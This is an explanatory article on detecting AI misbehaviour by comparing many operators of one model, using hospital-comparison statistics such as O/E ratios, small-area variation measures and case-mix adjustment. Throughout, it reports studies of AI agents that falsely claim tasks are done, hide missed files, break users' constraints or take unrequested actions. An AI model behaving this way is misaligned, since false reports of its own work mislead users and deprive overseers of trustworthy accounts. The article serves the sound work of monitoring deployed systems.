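# Comparing many operators of the same AI model to detect misbehaviour: methods from hospital statistics and their pitfalls

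## One model, many operators: the problem and the hospital comparison

When many organisations run the same AI model, comparing these operators is a proposed way to detect misbehaviour in the model. Analysts count an unwanted event in each operator's system, estimate how many to expect given the work that system receives, and investigate the systems where the two numbers are too far apart. The statistics come from health care, where they are used to compare death and complication rates between hospitals. Their use for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, is still largely an adaptation of the hospital methods, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published results from applying them across many operators of one model. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard record of interactions between experts and AI systems that would allow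 comparison across models and domains, but leaves the population-level claims to later studies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the best practices and even the terminology for monitoring deployed AI in general as nascent.

### How one model comes to run in many places

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. It can sell access over the internet or release the weights for others to download and run. An operator, which many laws call a "deployer", is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or workflow, such as an airline with a chat agent for refunds. The host is the company whose servers run the model, and may be the developer or a third party. A deployment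 is one operator's working system, made up of the model, instructions, tools, settings and host. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution* between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the operators who build on its service, and the end users.

These deployments can all use the same weights while differing in nearly everything else. An operator writes standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, decides which tools the model can use (for instance, whether it can only look up an order or also cancel one), and limits how long the model may work. The users and their tasks also differ.

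When a model's weights are public, the service also varies with the company that hosts it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at 29 hosting companies in late 2025 and found that 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, a Chinese model family. Hosts of nominally the same model differed in speed, how much text a request could contain and how they handled errors. Some hosts may also compress the weights to save money, so that their customers are not running quite the same model. Li and colleagues did not test for this, and conclude only that a model's name is not enough to identify the service a customer gets.

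### Misbehaviour as something to count

"Misbehaviour" can suggest bad intent, which nobody can determine from a transcript. Comparing operators therefore requires an outcome, which is an event that either occurred in a given conversation or did not. Since no human can read millions of conversations, an automated classifier called a judge usually decides whether the outcome occurred. The judge is most often another language model.

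The recurring outcome in the following sections is a false claim that a task is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund that does not appear in the airline's database. Advani found 616 such claims in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. False claims are also common in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, show how to define such an outcome without guessing at motives. They compare the agent's final response with the log of its actions and count an overclaim when,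 for example, the agent claims to have fully read files it never opened.

Breaking an explicit instruction is a second countable outcome, and taking an action that nobody requested is a third. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. The agent violated the developer's stated constraints in 38% of these episodes and took unrequested actions in 10%.

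Those last two percentages are shares of complaints, however, so they don't measure how often sessions go wrong. The choice of denominator can also change a rate a good deal. Smyth and colleagues counted 409 explicit overclaims in 1,140 test runs, or 35.9%. The same 409 make up 52.8% of the 774 runs in which the agent had left some file unopened. If one operator reported the first figure and another reported the second, their systems would seem to differ even if they behaved identically.

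### Five reasons for a difference

Suppose two operators of one model use the same outcome and the same denominator, and one has a rate of 0.8% and the other 0.4%. The gap may come from chance, case-mix, measurement, a local fault, or a fault in the model that the operators' inputs expose to different degrees.

Chance is the easiest explanation to underrate. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), in *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons*, illustrate it with five signatures by one person. The signatures all differ and could be ranked from best to worst, but the ranking would be worthless because the same stable process produced them all. Language models add another source of chance, since the same input can produce different outputs.

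Case-mix is the make-up of the work and users that a deployment receives, as far as it affects the outcome. Its effect can be large. Advani studied simulated conversations from the same eight model families in three lines of business. False claims of success occurred in about 10% of the airline and retail conversations but in only 15 of 4,050 telecoms conversations. In the telecoms simulation, the customer could check independently whether a fix had worked, which may have suppressed false claims, though Advani warns that one domain of this type is not enough to establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a telecoms company and an airline could run the same model with equal care and still have rates more than twenty times apart.

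Operators' reported rates can differ because they record or label conversations differently. One may keep full logs while another keeps only the closing messages, or they may use different labellers. Advani checked labels against human readers on the same 200 failed conversations. A search for set phrases agreed with the humans in 91.5% of cases, and the language model GPT-5 agreed in 83.5%. Two operators using different labellers would therefore report different rates for identical conversations.

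A local fault is misbehaviour confined to some deployments because of their instructions, tools, settings or host. A controlled experiment by Smyth and colleagues illustrates how a single instruction can cause one. They gave six models the same file reviews, with instructions either to delegate parts of the work to helper agents or not to delegate. For the Claude models, requiring delegation increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But among the incomplete reviews, it also increased the share in which the model hid or denied that it had missed files. Other comparisons are less clear. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot control, Anthropic's Opus model falsely claimed success in 34.2% of its failed attempts in one software set-up and 26.8% in another. Each set-up had only 75 attempts in total, and chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

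The remaining possibility is an input-triggered fault, a flaw in the model itself that appears only on certain kinds of input. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that, with tasks and tools held fixed, a change to formal wording raised the share of tasks in which an agent made no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2%. If a private bank's customers write more formally than a games company's, the bank will see far more of this failure, even if nothing is wrong with its own instructions or tools. In the monthly figures this would look just like case-mix, because in both situations the rate follows the inputs. However, the developer needs to repair an input-triggered fault, whereas a difference in how hard the operators' work is only calls for a fairer comparison.

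### What hospitals have in common with operators, and what they do not

Health researchers arrived at almost the same list. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) attributes differences in patients' outcomes to case-mix, data collection, chance or quality of care, and Lovaglio's *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* (2012) uses the same four headings. The lists are similar because patients are not assigned to hospitals at random, and neither are users to operators. A hospital that takes the sickest people may therefore have the most deaths even if its surgeons are the best. Because nobody observes quality directly, Lovaglio calls a verdict of poor care a "diagnosis through exclusion", which becomes plausible only after the other explanations have failed. For AI deployments, the heading "quality of care" has to be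 split into local faults and input-triggered faults, because different organisations would have to fix them.

Hospital comparisons have also influenced real decisions. The University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes the statistician David Spiegelhalter's part in a 2010 inquiry that ended children's heart surgery in Oxford. It also describes a 2013 analysis of revised data that contributed to the restart of such surgery in Leeds. In *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance*, Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues (2004) warned that managers often read too much into comparative death rates and then impose capricious sanctions and give undeserved rewards. Publishing a ranking of AI operators would carry the same risk.

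The main difference from hospitals is that operators of one model all use the same weights, while hospitals employ different doctors. Lovaglio lists the medical team's skill among the factors that can cause real differences in outcomes. A closer medical parallel would be a single surgical team working in 200 buildings at once, each with its own patients, equipment and rules.

Because the operators all use the same model, a high rate at one of them can't be due to a worse model, provided that the hosts really run the same weights. Once chance, case-mix and measurement have been ruled out, the cause must lie in what surrounds the model or in how the model reacts to that operator's inputs. However, comparing operators can't reveal a shared fault that raises the outcome rate equally in every deployment. When a developer replaces the model behind its service, all the operators on that service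 may also get new behaviour on the same day, whereas no health system replaces all its medical staff at once. An investigator can also send an identical request to every deployment, which is impossible with a patient.

### An invented example and four quantities

An invented example will make the methods concrete. Imagine 200 operators of one customer-support agent, who together handle 2 million conversations a month. The outcome is "falsely says a task was done", and it occurs in 0.5% of conversations. Short tasks have a rate of 0.25% and long tasks a rate of 1.5%, and 20% of conversations are long. The figures fit together:

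0.80 × 0.25% + 0.20 × 1.5% = 0.2% + 0.3% = 0.5%

That makes 10,000 false claims a month, 6,000 of them from the long conversations. The average operator has 10,000 conversations, though some have far fewer or far more. These numbers are all hypothetical. The assumption that long tasks are worse may not hold everywhere either. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks with everyday apps, Advani found that false claims made up 88% of failures on the easy tasks and 70% on the hardest ones.

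The observed count, O, is the number of outcomes that the judge found in a deployment. The expected count, E, is the number that the deployment would have if the reference rates, here 0.25% and 1.5%, applied to its own case-mix:

E = (short conversations × 0.0025) + (long conversations × 0.015)

An operator with 8,000 short and 2,000 long conversations has an expected count of 20 + 30 = 50. If 4,000 of the 10,000 are long, the expected count rises to 15 + 60 = 75. The O/E ratio is the observed count divided by the expected count. A ratio of 1 means that the deployment had as many outcomes as expected for its mix of work, and 1.5 means that it had 50% more.

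The standard error measures how much a number typically varies by chance. For a rare event that occurs independently in each conversation, the standard error of the count is roughly the square root of the expected count, E. If E is 50, the standard error is about 7, so a deployment with nothing wrong would have a count between 36 and 64 (two standard errors either way) in about 95% of months. For a rate p in n conversations, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a rate of 0.5% in 10,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points.

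Three invented operators show why all four quantities are necessary.

| Operator | Conversations | Share long | O | E | O/E | Standard errors above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 20% | 75 | 50 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 10,000 | 40% | 75 | 75 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 400 | 20% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Operators A and B have the same raw rate, 0.75%, well above the group's 0.5%. B's long conversations account for its entire excess. A has the usual mix of work, and chance would produce 75 or more outcomes in fewer than one month in a thousand. Operator C has the same O/E ratio as A, but its expected count is only 2, so chance would produce three or more outcomes in about one month in three. Only A gives grounds for suspicion, and we cannot tell from the table whether the cause is a lax judge, a badly written instruction, or customers whose requests happen to trigger a flaw in the model.

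## Small-area variation: do operators differ by more than chance?

It helps to check whether operators differ by more than chance predicts before looking for the one with the worst record. If they don't, one of them will still have the highest rate, and an investigator who looks for the cause will be trying to explain chance variation. Health researchers have worked on this problem since the 1930s. Their method, small-area variation analysis, compares how often people in neighbouring districts receive a given treatment.

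### Tonsils in England and Vermont

The British physician J. Alison Glover began the study of small-area variation in 1938 with *The incidence of tonsillectomy in school children*. *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care* (Goodman, 2019) reproduces some of Glover's figures. Surgeons removed the tonsils of 5.7 in every 100 children in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge. The number of these operations on elementary school children in England and Wales rose from 42,004 in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931, without a matching change in their health. According to *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2021), Glover compared children with similar illnesses in similar neighbourhoods and attributed the differences to medical opinion.

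*Small area variations in health care delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973), the American study that made the subject famous, found wide differences between neighbouring communities in Vermont in resources, spending and use of services. Vermont was small, rural and demographically uniform, and the researchers had expected to find communities that received too little care, according to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*. Children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury, according to *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*, Kent Stater's newspaper column about Wennberg. Wennberg and Gittelsohn inferred that doctors were unsure how well many treatments worked, and they considered too much care as likely a problem as too little.

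### Spread when nothing differs

When counts are small, chance alone can produce large ratios, so a tenfold difference between two towns is not conclusive by itself. Suppose the 200 imaginary operators were identical in every way that matters, and each had only 400 conversations a month and an expected count of 2 false claims. By chance, about 27 of them would have no false claims, and about three would have six or more, at least three times the average.

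Diehr, Cain and colleagues (1994) warn in *An Empirical Study of Small-Area Variation for ICD-9 Surgical Procedures* that rare events, small populations, repeat admissions and a badly chosen statistic can each make variation look high when the underlying rates are equal. Having more conversations per operator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If all 200 operators had 10,000 conversations and an expected count of 50 each, the highest count would still usually be a little more than twice the lowest.

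### Measuring the spread

Several statistics summarise how much the units in a group differ, and they can give very different results. For example, suppose four operators each have 10,000 conversations, the usual mix of work and an expected count of 50. If their observed counts are 35, 40, 50 and 75, their rates are 0.35%, 0.40%, 0.50% and 0.75%.

The extremal quotient is the highest rate divided by the lowest:

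0.75 / 0.35 = 2.1

The extremal quotient is easy to understand, but it uses only the highest and lowest operator rates. It also tends to grow with the number of operators, so a quotient of 2.1 that would be striking among four operators of this size would be unremarkable among 200.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean:

0.178 / 0.5 = 0.36

This uses all the operators, but it mixes real differences with chance.

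The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 4.5 + 2 + 0 + 12.5 = 19

If the operators have the same underlying rate, χ² averages one less than the number of operators, which is 3 here. Chance alone would produce a χ² of 19 or more in fewer than one month in 3,000. χ² is therefore a good test of whether any real spread exists, but a poor measure of its size, because χ² would double if every operator had twice as many conversations and the same O/E ratio.

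The systematic component of variation, or SCV, is an attempt to subtract chance. For k operators:

SCV = (1/k) Σ [(O − E)² / E² − 1/E]

The first term in the brackets is the squared relative gap between observed and expected. The second, 1/E, is the average size that this squared gap would have through chance alone. For the four operators:

SCV = (0.09 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 − 0.02 = 0.075

The square root of 0.075 is 0.27, so the operators' underlying rates typically lie about 27% above or below the average.

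The empirical Bayes variance comes from a two-layer model. Each operator has an unknown true ratio r, and its observed count follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with mean E × r. The logarithms of the true ratios follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The value of σ² that best fits the four operators' data (the maximum-likelihood estimate) is about 0.07, close to the SCV.

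Diehr and colleagues prefer another statistic, the CVA, a coefficient of variation with chance removed. For operators of equal size and without repeat events, the formula is:

CVA² = [χ² − (k − 1)] / [(k − 1) × E] = 16 / 150 = 0.107

The CVA is the square root, 0.33.

These measures diverge when a small operator joins the group. Suppose a fifth operator has 400 conversations, an expected count of 2 and no false claims. An ordinary operator of that size would have no false claims in about one month in seven.

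| Measure | Four operators | With the small fifth operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal quotient | 2.1 | Undefined (division by zero) |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Chi-squared (average under chance alone) | 19 (3) | 21 (4) |
| SCV | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| CVA | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Empirical Bayes variance | about 0.07 | about 0.07 |

One uninformative operator more than doubles the SCV. If that operator had had the expected two false claims, the SCV would have been −0.04, which amounts to no spread. The SCV weights all units equally, and Diehr and colleagues suspect this is why it is sometimes erratic. The empirical Bayes model gives little weight to an operator with little data, so σ² changes by less than 0.01 in either case.

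### How small is too small?

Diehr and colleagues studied 153 surgical procedures in 28 counties of Washington State and calculated how much of the observed variation chance would explain. That share depends mainly on the expected number of cases in the smallest county. For a procedure with typical variation and no repeat admissions, chance explains 27% to 91% of the variation if the expected number is one, 4% to 51% if it is ten, and 1% to 29% if it is 25. At 1,000 cases, chance explains about 1% at most. The ranges are wide because the other counties may be the same size as the smallest or much larger.

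They recommend a formal test whenever the expected count in the smallest area is ten cases or fewer. With a false-claim rate of 0.5%, an operator needs 2,000 conversations a month to reach an expected count of ten. A positive test would not be surprising, however, because all but three of the 153 procedures varied more than expected by chance, and 200 real operators would probably do the same for almost any outcome.

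### One user, many conversations

The calculations so far assume that outcomes are independent. Hospital admissions often break this assumption, because the same patient may return several times in a year. Diehr and colleagues correct for this with a multiple admission factor, which is essentially the variance of the number of admissions per person divided by its mean. For a rare procedure that nobody has twice, the factor is about 1. They multiply the chance term in the SCV by this factor, so a factor of 4 changes 1/E to 4/E. Chance could then account for as much as 29% of the variation even if the smallest county had 100 expected admissions, compared with 9% if there were no repeat admissions.

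For AI operators, the equivalent is one user with many conversations. A customer whose refund never arrives may ask again and receive the same false confirmation. If every affected customer has four such conversations, the factor is 4, and 50 false claims provide about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. The chance term for the four operators rises from 0.02 to 0.08, which reduces their SCV from 0.075 to 0.015. Dividing the χ² of 19 by 4 gives 4.75, and chance would produce a value at least that high in about one month in five.

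The same four counts can be overwhelming evidence of a real difference or too little evidence to act on, depending on how many people produced them. A script that sends one request every hour would have the same effect as a persistent customer. The simplest remedy is to count affected users instead of conversations, but this works only if the operator can link conversations to users.

### Which measure to use

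In the most thorough comparison of these statistics, *Is there much variation in variation?* (2009), Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues used 2002 data from 147 Spanish health areas that together held 75% of the country's population. They chose six procedures, some common and some rare, some known to vary a lot between areas and others little. For each procedure they used a parametric bootstrap, generating many artificial data sets in which every area had the same underlying rates for each age and sex, and compared the spread in these with the spread in the real data. All six procedures varied by more than chance, including hip fracture, a standard example of low variation.

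The real data also show that χ² can mislead when used to compare variation, because it grows with the number of cases. It was 2,395 for hip fractures and 1,171 for leg amputations, but hip fractures were nearly five times as common. The SCV gives the opposite order, with 0.07 for hip fractures and 0.20 for amputations.

Ibáñez and colleagues then simulated areas with known differences. They raised the risk by 20% or 60% in 10, 20 or 40 of the 147 areas and generated 2,000 data sets for each of the six combinations. When the underlying differences were the same, the extremal quotient and the coefficients of variation made a rare procedure look more variable than a common one, while χ² made the common procedure look more variable. Only the SCV and the empirical Bayes variance were unaffected by how common the procedure was. Of the two, they preferred empirical Bayes because its estimates were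 more precise for rare procedures, and it detected real differences almost as often as χ² did.

Howard's (1998) thesis, which also used simulation, ranked the measures differently. It found χ² and the coefficient of variation interpretable and adequately powerful, but not the SCV or the extremal quotient. The Spanish simulations also left out repeat admissions and covered only a few patterns of difference. Still, the results are compatible with using χ² to test for spread and empirical Bayes to measure it. That seems a sensible starting point for AI operators too, particularly for comparing outcomes whose frequencies differ as much as those of false claims and unrequested actions.

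### From variation to discretion

Health researchers often go straight from the size of the spread to its cause. Van Munster and colleagues give a common rule of thumb for the SCV, which researchers usually multiply by 100 for this purpose. A value above 5 indicates differences in practice style or medical discretion, and one above 10 indicates very high variation. The four operators would have a value of 7.5. But no number can establish discretion by itself, and the full argument needs several steps:

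1. Treatment rates differ between areas by more than chance predicts.
2. Patients' needs and wishes do not differ enough to explain this.
3. The rest of the difference must therefore come from doctors' decisions.
4. Doctors decide differently because they are uncertain which treatment is best.
5. Some patients therefore receive the wrong amount of care, and better evidence or feedback would correct it.

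There is decent evidence that doctors' decisions matter. Van Munster and colleagues describe a 1958 report in which doctors selected 61% of 1,000 children for tonsillectomy. After three re-examinations by other doctors, the figure was 94%. Since the children were the same, differences in need cannot explain the change. The pattern across procedures also fits the uncertainty explanation. Goodman and Goodman (2017) point out in *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* that almost everyone who breaks a hip has surgery, so rates of hip surgery closely follow the number of fractures. Tonsillectomy leaves much more room for judgement, and its rates vary far more.

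The weak point in attributing the variation to doctors' decisions is that the argument works by elimination. Love (2013), in *Variation in medical practice*, objects that researchers define practice variation as whatever remains after they have adjusted for other factors. Anything they failed to measure, including differences in the patients, is then counted as discretion. Love also notes that most of the data describe areas, while the explanation concerns individual doctors. A district with an average rate could contain one surgeon who operates very often and another who hardly operates at all.

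Mark Chassin argued that high rates come from enthusiastic doctors who are sure of themselves, rather than from uncertainty. In support, Love cites a study of breast screening in which rates varied as much for age groups with clear medical advice as for those without it. If enthusiasm is the cause, more evidence may not do much to reduce the variation. Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of tonsil surgery and found no evidence that better guidelines had reduced the variation.

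Inferring wrong care from variation is the least secure step. Chassin, Lucian Leape and others checked whether treatments were medically appropriate and compared the results with local rates. Chassin found plenty of inappropriate care, but neither the level nor the variability of the rates explained it, and Love says the search for such a link has in general had limited success. Patients in an area with few operations may be going without ones they need. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* cites a 6.5-fold range in rates between areas of Australia and acknowledges that small-area studies cannot determine which rate is appropriate.

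### When the discretion is in instructions and tools

Operators of one model exercise discretion when they choose its instructions, tools and limits. These choices are written down, so the argument is easier to test than in medicine, where one surgeon's judgement can't be copied to another. An investigator can copy one operator's instructions into another's deployment and see whether the rate changes.

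Ruling out other explanations is less reliable here, though, because the remaining variation may come from faults triggered by particular inputs as well as from operators' choices. A high rate therefore doesn't show that an operator configured anything badly.

Whether a low rate is good depends on the outcome. Goodman and Goodman distinguish "effective care", such as childhood vaccination, where the right rate is close to 100%, from "preference-sensitive care", where each option has its own benefits and harms and no single rate is right. False claims resemble effective care because they also have a single right rate, which is zero. Handing a conversation to a human resembles preference-sensitive care. A low rate of false claims can still mislead if an operator's agent attempts only the easy requests and passes the difficult ones to staff.

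Their remaining category, "supply-sensitive care", covers services that people use more where there is more capacity. Hospital admission rates among elderly Americans vary two- to threefold between areas and depend strongly on the number of local beds. Tools may have a similar effect on agents, because only an agent that can issue refunds can issue one that nobody requested.

None of these measures would detect a fault that is equally common at every operator. If the model falsely confirmed one refund in ten at all 200 operators, χ² would still be close to 199, the value expected from chance alone, and the empirical Bayes variance would be close to zero.

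## Case-mix adjustment: what would be expected from this operator's work?

Some of the spread between operators comes from the work they receive, and case-mix adjustment tries to remove that part. The need for it is old. In *Risk adjustment for performance measurement*, Iezzoni cites a critic who in 1864 dismissed a comparison involving a London hospital as fallacious. But adjustment can make a comparison less fair, so it matters which facts about a conversation go into it and who records them.

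### Two operators, before and after

Suppose two operators, A and B (not the ones in the earlier table), have 10,000 conversations each. Long tasks make up 40% of A's work and 10% of B's. The judge finds 80 false claims at A and 60 at B. At the group's overall rate of 0.5%, each would have 50, so A looks bad and B looks only a little high.

The usual way to adjust is indirect standardisation, which is the formal name for the expected-count calculation introduced earlier. The analyst pools the conversations of all operators to find the reference rate for each type of work, here 0.25% for short tasks and 1.5% for long ones, and applies those rates to each operator's own mix. With 40% long tasks, A's expected count is 75, as in the earlier example. For B it is:

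E = 9,000 × 0.0025 + 1,000 × 0.015 = 22.5 + 15 = 37.5

A Z-score then expresses the gap in standard errors. Spiegelhalter (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, proposes Z-scores as a common scale for very different hospital indicators, which helps a regulator who has to watch more than 200,000 of them for excess deaths. A convenient version for counts is:

Z = 2(√O − √E)

The square-root formula works because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the mean, unless it is very small. The simpler formula (O − E)/√E makes high counts look somewhat more extreme than they are. For 80 outcomes against an expected 50, it gives 4.2, while the square-root formula gives 3.75 and the exact Poisson probability corresponds to a z-score of about 3.8.

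| Operator | Long tasks | O | E at the overall rate | Z | E for its own work | O/E | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80 | 50 | 3.75 | 75 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 10% | 60 | 50 | 1.35 | 37.5 | 1.60 | 3.24 |

After adjustment, B stands out rather than A. With 75 false claims expected, A would have 80 or more by chance in about three months out of ten. With 37.5 expected, B would have 60 or more by chance in fewer than one month in a thousand. An investigator with only the raw rates would have spent the month on A.

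Because the reference rates are pooled, a large operator with a fault can distort them. Suppose one company handles 100,000 of the group's 400,000 long conversations and makes false claims in 3% of them, while the rate everywhere else is 1%. The pooled rate is then 1.5%, so the faulty operator's O/E ratio on long tasks is 2, compared with 3 if it were measured against its peers alone. Any other operator could make false claims on long tasks 50% more often than its peers without exceeding its expected count. Leaving the large operator out of the reference rates solves this, but someone must notice the problem first.

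### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation works the other way round. Indirect standardisation applies the group's rates to the operator's work, whereas direct standardisation applies the operator's own rates to a common mix of work. This requires knowing how the outcomes divide between short and long tasks. Say that A's 80 false claims were 16 in short tasks and 64 in long ones, and B's 60 were 36 and 24. With the group's mix of 80% short and 20% long as the common standard:

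A: 0.8 × 0.267% + 0.2 × 1.6% = 0.53%

B: 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 2.4% = 0.80%

Dividing by the group's 0.5% gives 1.07 and 1.6, exactly the O/E ratios. The two methods agree here because each operator exceeds the group's rate by the same proportion in short tasks as in long ones.

Direct standardisation can mislead because it relies on all of an operator's own rates, including those based on very little data. An operator with 400 conversations might have only ten long ones. A single false claim among those ten makes its rate for long tasks 10%, which adds 2 percentage points to its standardised rate, four times the whole group's average. Under indirect standardisation, the same operator's expected count is 1.1, so one false claim is about what we would predict.

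Empty groups are worse, because they contribute nothing to a hospital's standardised rate. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example with two hospitals, one of which admits no children. That hospital's death rates for adults and for the elderly are 20% higher than the other's. But children make up a quarter of the standard population and have a high death rate, so leaving them out gives it a standardised rate of 12 deaths per 100 admissions against 15, which makes it look 20% better. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one again gives 16 against 15, which correctly shows it as worse but understates the gap. Nicholl and colleagues also examined about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, with more than 5,000 combinations of diagnosis, age and other characteristics, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients.

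### The regression version

Operators would have the same trouble as soon as an analyst considered more than task length. Ten kinds of task, 20 languages and five kinds of user make 1,000 combinations, and most operators would have no conversations at all in most of them. Logistic regression avoids the problem by estimating the effect of each characteristic instead of a rate for each combination. An invented model with two characteristics might look like this, where p is the probability of a false claim and each characteristic counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

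log(p / (1 − p)) = −5.99 + 1.80 × (long task) + 0.69 × (language other than English)

The analyst fits a statistical model to the conversations of all operators together and uses it to calculate p, the probability of misbehaviour, for each conversation. For a task in English, p is 0.25% if the task is short and 1.5% if it is long. In another language, the figures are 0.5% and 2.9%. The analyst then adds up p over each operator's conversations to get E, the number of conversations expected to involve misbehaviour.

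The model above assumes that a change of language multiplies the odds of a false claim by the same factor for short and long tasks. If that is wrong, the analyst has to add an interaction, a further term for long tasks in other languages. Nicholl and colleagues note that regression with every possible interaction gives the same expected counts as sorting conversations into groups. Regression can also use continuous quantities, such as the length of the user's first message. With only a few centres, the analyst can include a term for each centre in the model and skip standardisation, but this may not be feasible with many.

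### Two O/E ratios are not comparable

Because E depends on the operator's own work, each O/E ratio has its own yardstick. Suppose B's 60 false claims had been 45 in short tasks and 15 in long ones. Its rates would be 0.5% and 1.5%, which is twice the reference rate for short tasks and exactly average for long ones. Its O/E ratio would still be 1.6. Now give a system that behaves identically A's mix of work:

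O = 6,000 × 0.005 + 4,000 × 0.015 = 30 + 60 = 90

O/E = 90 / 75 = 1.2

The system behaves the same way for both operators, but their ratios are 1.6 and 1.2 because it is bad at short tasks and B's customers bring more of those. Direct standardisation gives both operators a rate of 0.7%, or 1.4 times the average. Nicholl and colleagues construct a similar example with two hospitals. Both have the same death rate among high-risk patients and the same rate among low-risk patients, but their standardised ratios are 105 and 112.

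An O/E ratio can therefore show whether an operator does worse than average on the work it receives, but ranking operators by their ratios can mislead. The size of this problem depends on how much the operators' work differs. Nicholl and colleagues propose a compromise called direct risk standardisation. It predicts each patient's risk with the regression model, sorts patients into about ten risk bands with similar numbers of deaths, and directly standardises across the bands. Nearly every hospital has patients in every band, so the gaps disappear. In their English data, the results were very close to the ordinary indirect ratios, and across nine emergency centres the two differed by at most 0.03.

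That is reassuring about hospitals, most of which treat a broad range of patients. A bank and a games company may have far less work in common than two general hospitals, so the indirect ratios of AI operators could be less comparable. Risk bands would help, but they would leave little data on each operator in each band. If the group's 10,000 monthly false claims were split evenly across ten bands, an average operator would have about five in each.

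### When adjustment adds bias

Everything so far assumes that a "long task" means the same thing at every operator. Consider a third operator, D, with 10,000 conversations, the usual 20% of long tasks and 50 false claims. D is completely ordinary. But its software labels tasks carelessly, and its logs record only 5% of them as long. The expected count becomes:

E = 9,500 × 0.0025 + 500 × 0.015 = 23.75 + 7.5 = 31.25

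The Z-score is 2(√50 − √31.25), or about 3. Without adjustment it would have been zero, so the adjustment has created the outlier.

Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) illustrate the same error with two imaginary hospitals in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*. Each hospital has 7,000 patients, equally ill and equally well treated, and 1,500 deaths. One under-records its patients' other illnesses, which reduces its expected deaths to 743 and raises its standardised ratio to 202, against 100 for the other. Mohammed and colleagues call this an instance of the "constant risk fallacy", the mistaken assumption that a recorded characteristic carries the same risk everywhere, which the health researcher Jon Nicholl had pointed out earlier.

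The assumption can also fail when records are accurate, because the same characteristic can carry a different risk in different places. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* gives the example of diabetes, which is more dangerous in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, an English suburb. Adjusting for its average effect makes the expected number of deaths among diabetics too low in Glasgow and too high in Four Oaks. The label "urgent" could easily cause the same problem in a comparison of AI operators. If one company marks nearly every ticket as urgent, its urgent tickets are mostly routine, and an adjustment based on all operators' urgent tickets will treat too many of its false claims as expected.

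Mohammed and colleagues also tested for the problem in real data from four hospitals in the West Midlands. They used the adjustment method behind England's published hospital death ratios, developed by the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London. For each hospital, they checked whether each patient characteristic had a stronger or weaker link with death than in the national model. The effects of sex and social deprivation were consistent, and the discrepancy for age was tiny. But emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the model allowed for, depending on the hospital and year. The effect of the Charlson index, which scores a patient's other illnesses from 0 to 6, also varied. Over the index's full range, the error ranged from a 39% reduction to a 50% increase in the odds of death.

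The likely reasons were differences in how hospitals recorded diagnoses and admitted patients. As the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient over three years, the discrepancy in the Charlson index shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The hospital with the lowest death ratio had the highest Charlson scores, yet its crude death rate and lengths of stay did not suggest that its patients were sicker. The share of emergency admissions discharged on the same day also varied between hospitals, from 10.4% to 20.4%, and these patients died less than half as often as other emergency patients.

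Aylin, Bottle and Jarman of the Dr Foster Unit accepted in *Monitoring mortality* (2009) that poor coding affects the ratios, but they called the hypothetical example extreme and artificial and said the question was how large the effect is. They have a point, since leaving patients' other illnesses out of the adjustment altogether changed the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of English hospital trusts. But the hospitals most affected are also the most likely to be flagged, so an operator in D's position can take little reassurance from a small average effect.

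There is stronger evidence that adjustment can fail in general. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four case-mix adjustment strategies on comparisons with known bias, and none removed it adequately. According to Mohammed and colleagues, the unadjusted results in that research agreed better with randomised trials, on average, than the adjusted ones did.

### Catching the error

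The test that Mohammed and colleagues used would work for D too. Of the 1,500 long tasks that D mislabels as short, about 22 or 23 end in a false claim. D's logs therefore contain about 42 false claims in the 9,500 conversations labelled short, compared with 24 expected at the reference rate. The 500 labelled long contain about 8, as expected, so the whole excess is in conversations labelled short.

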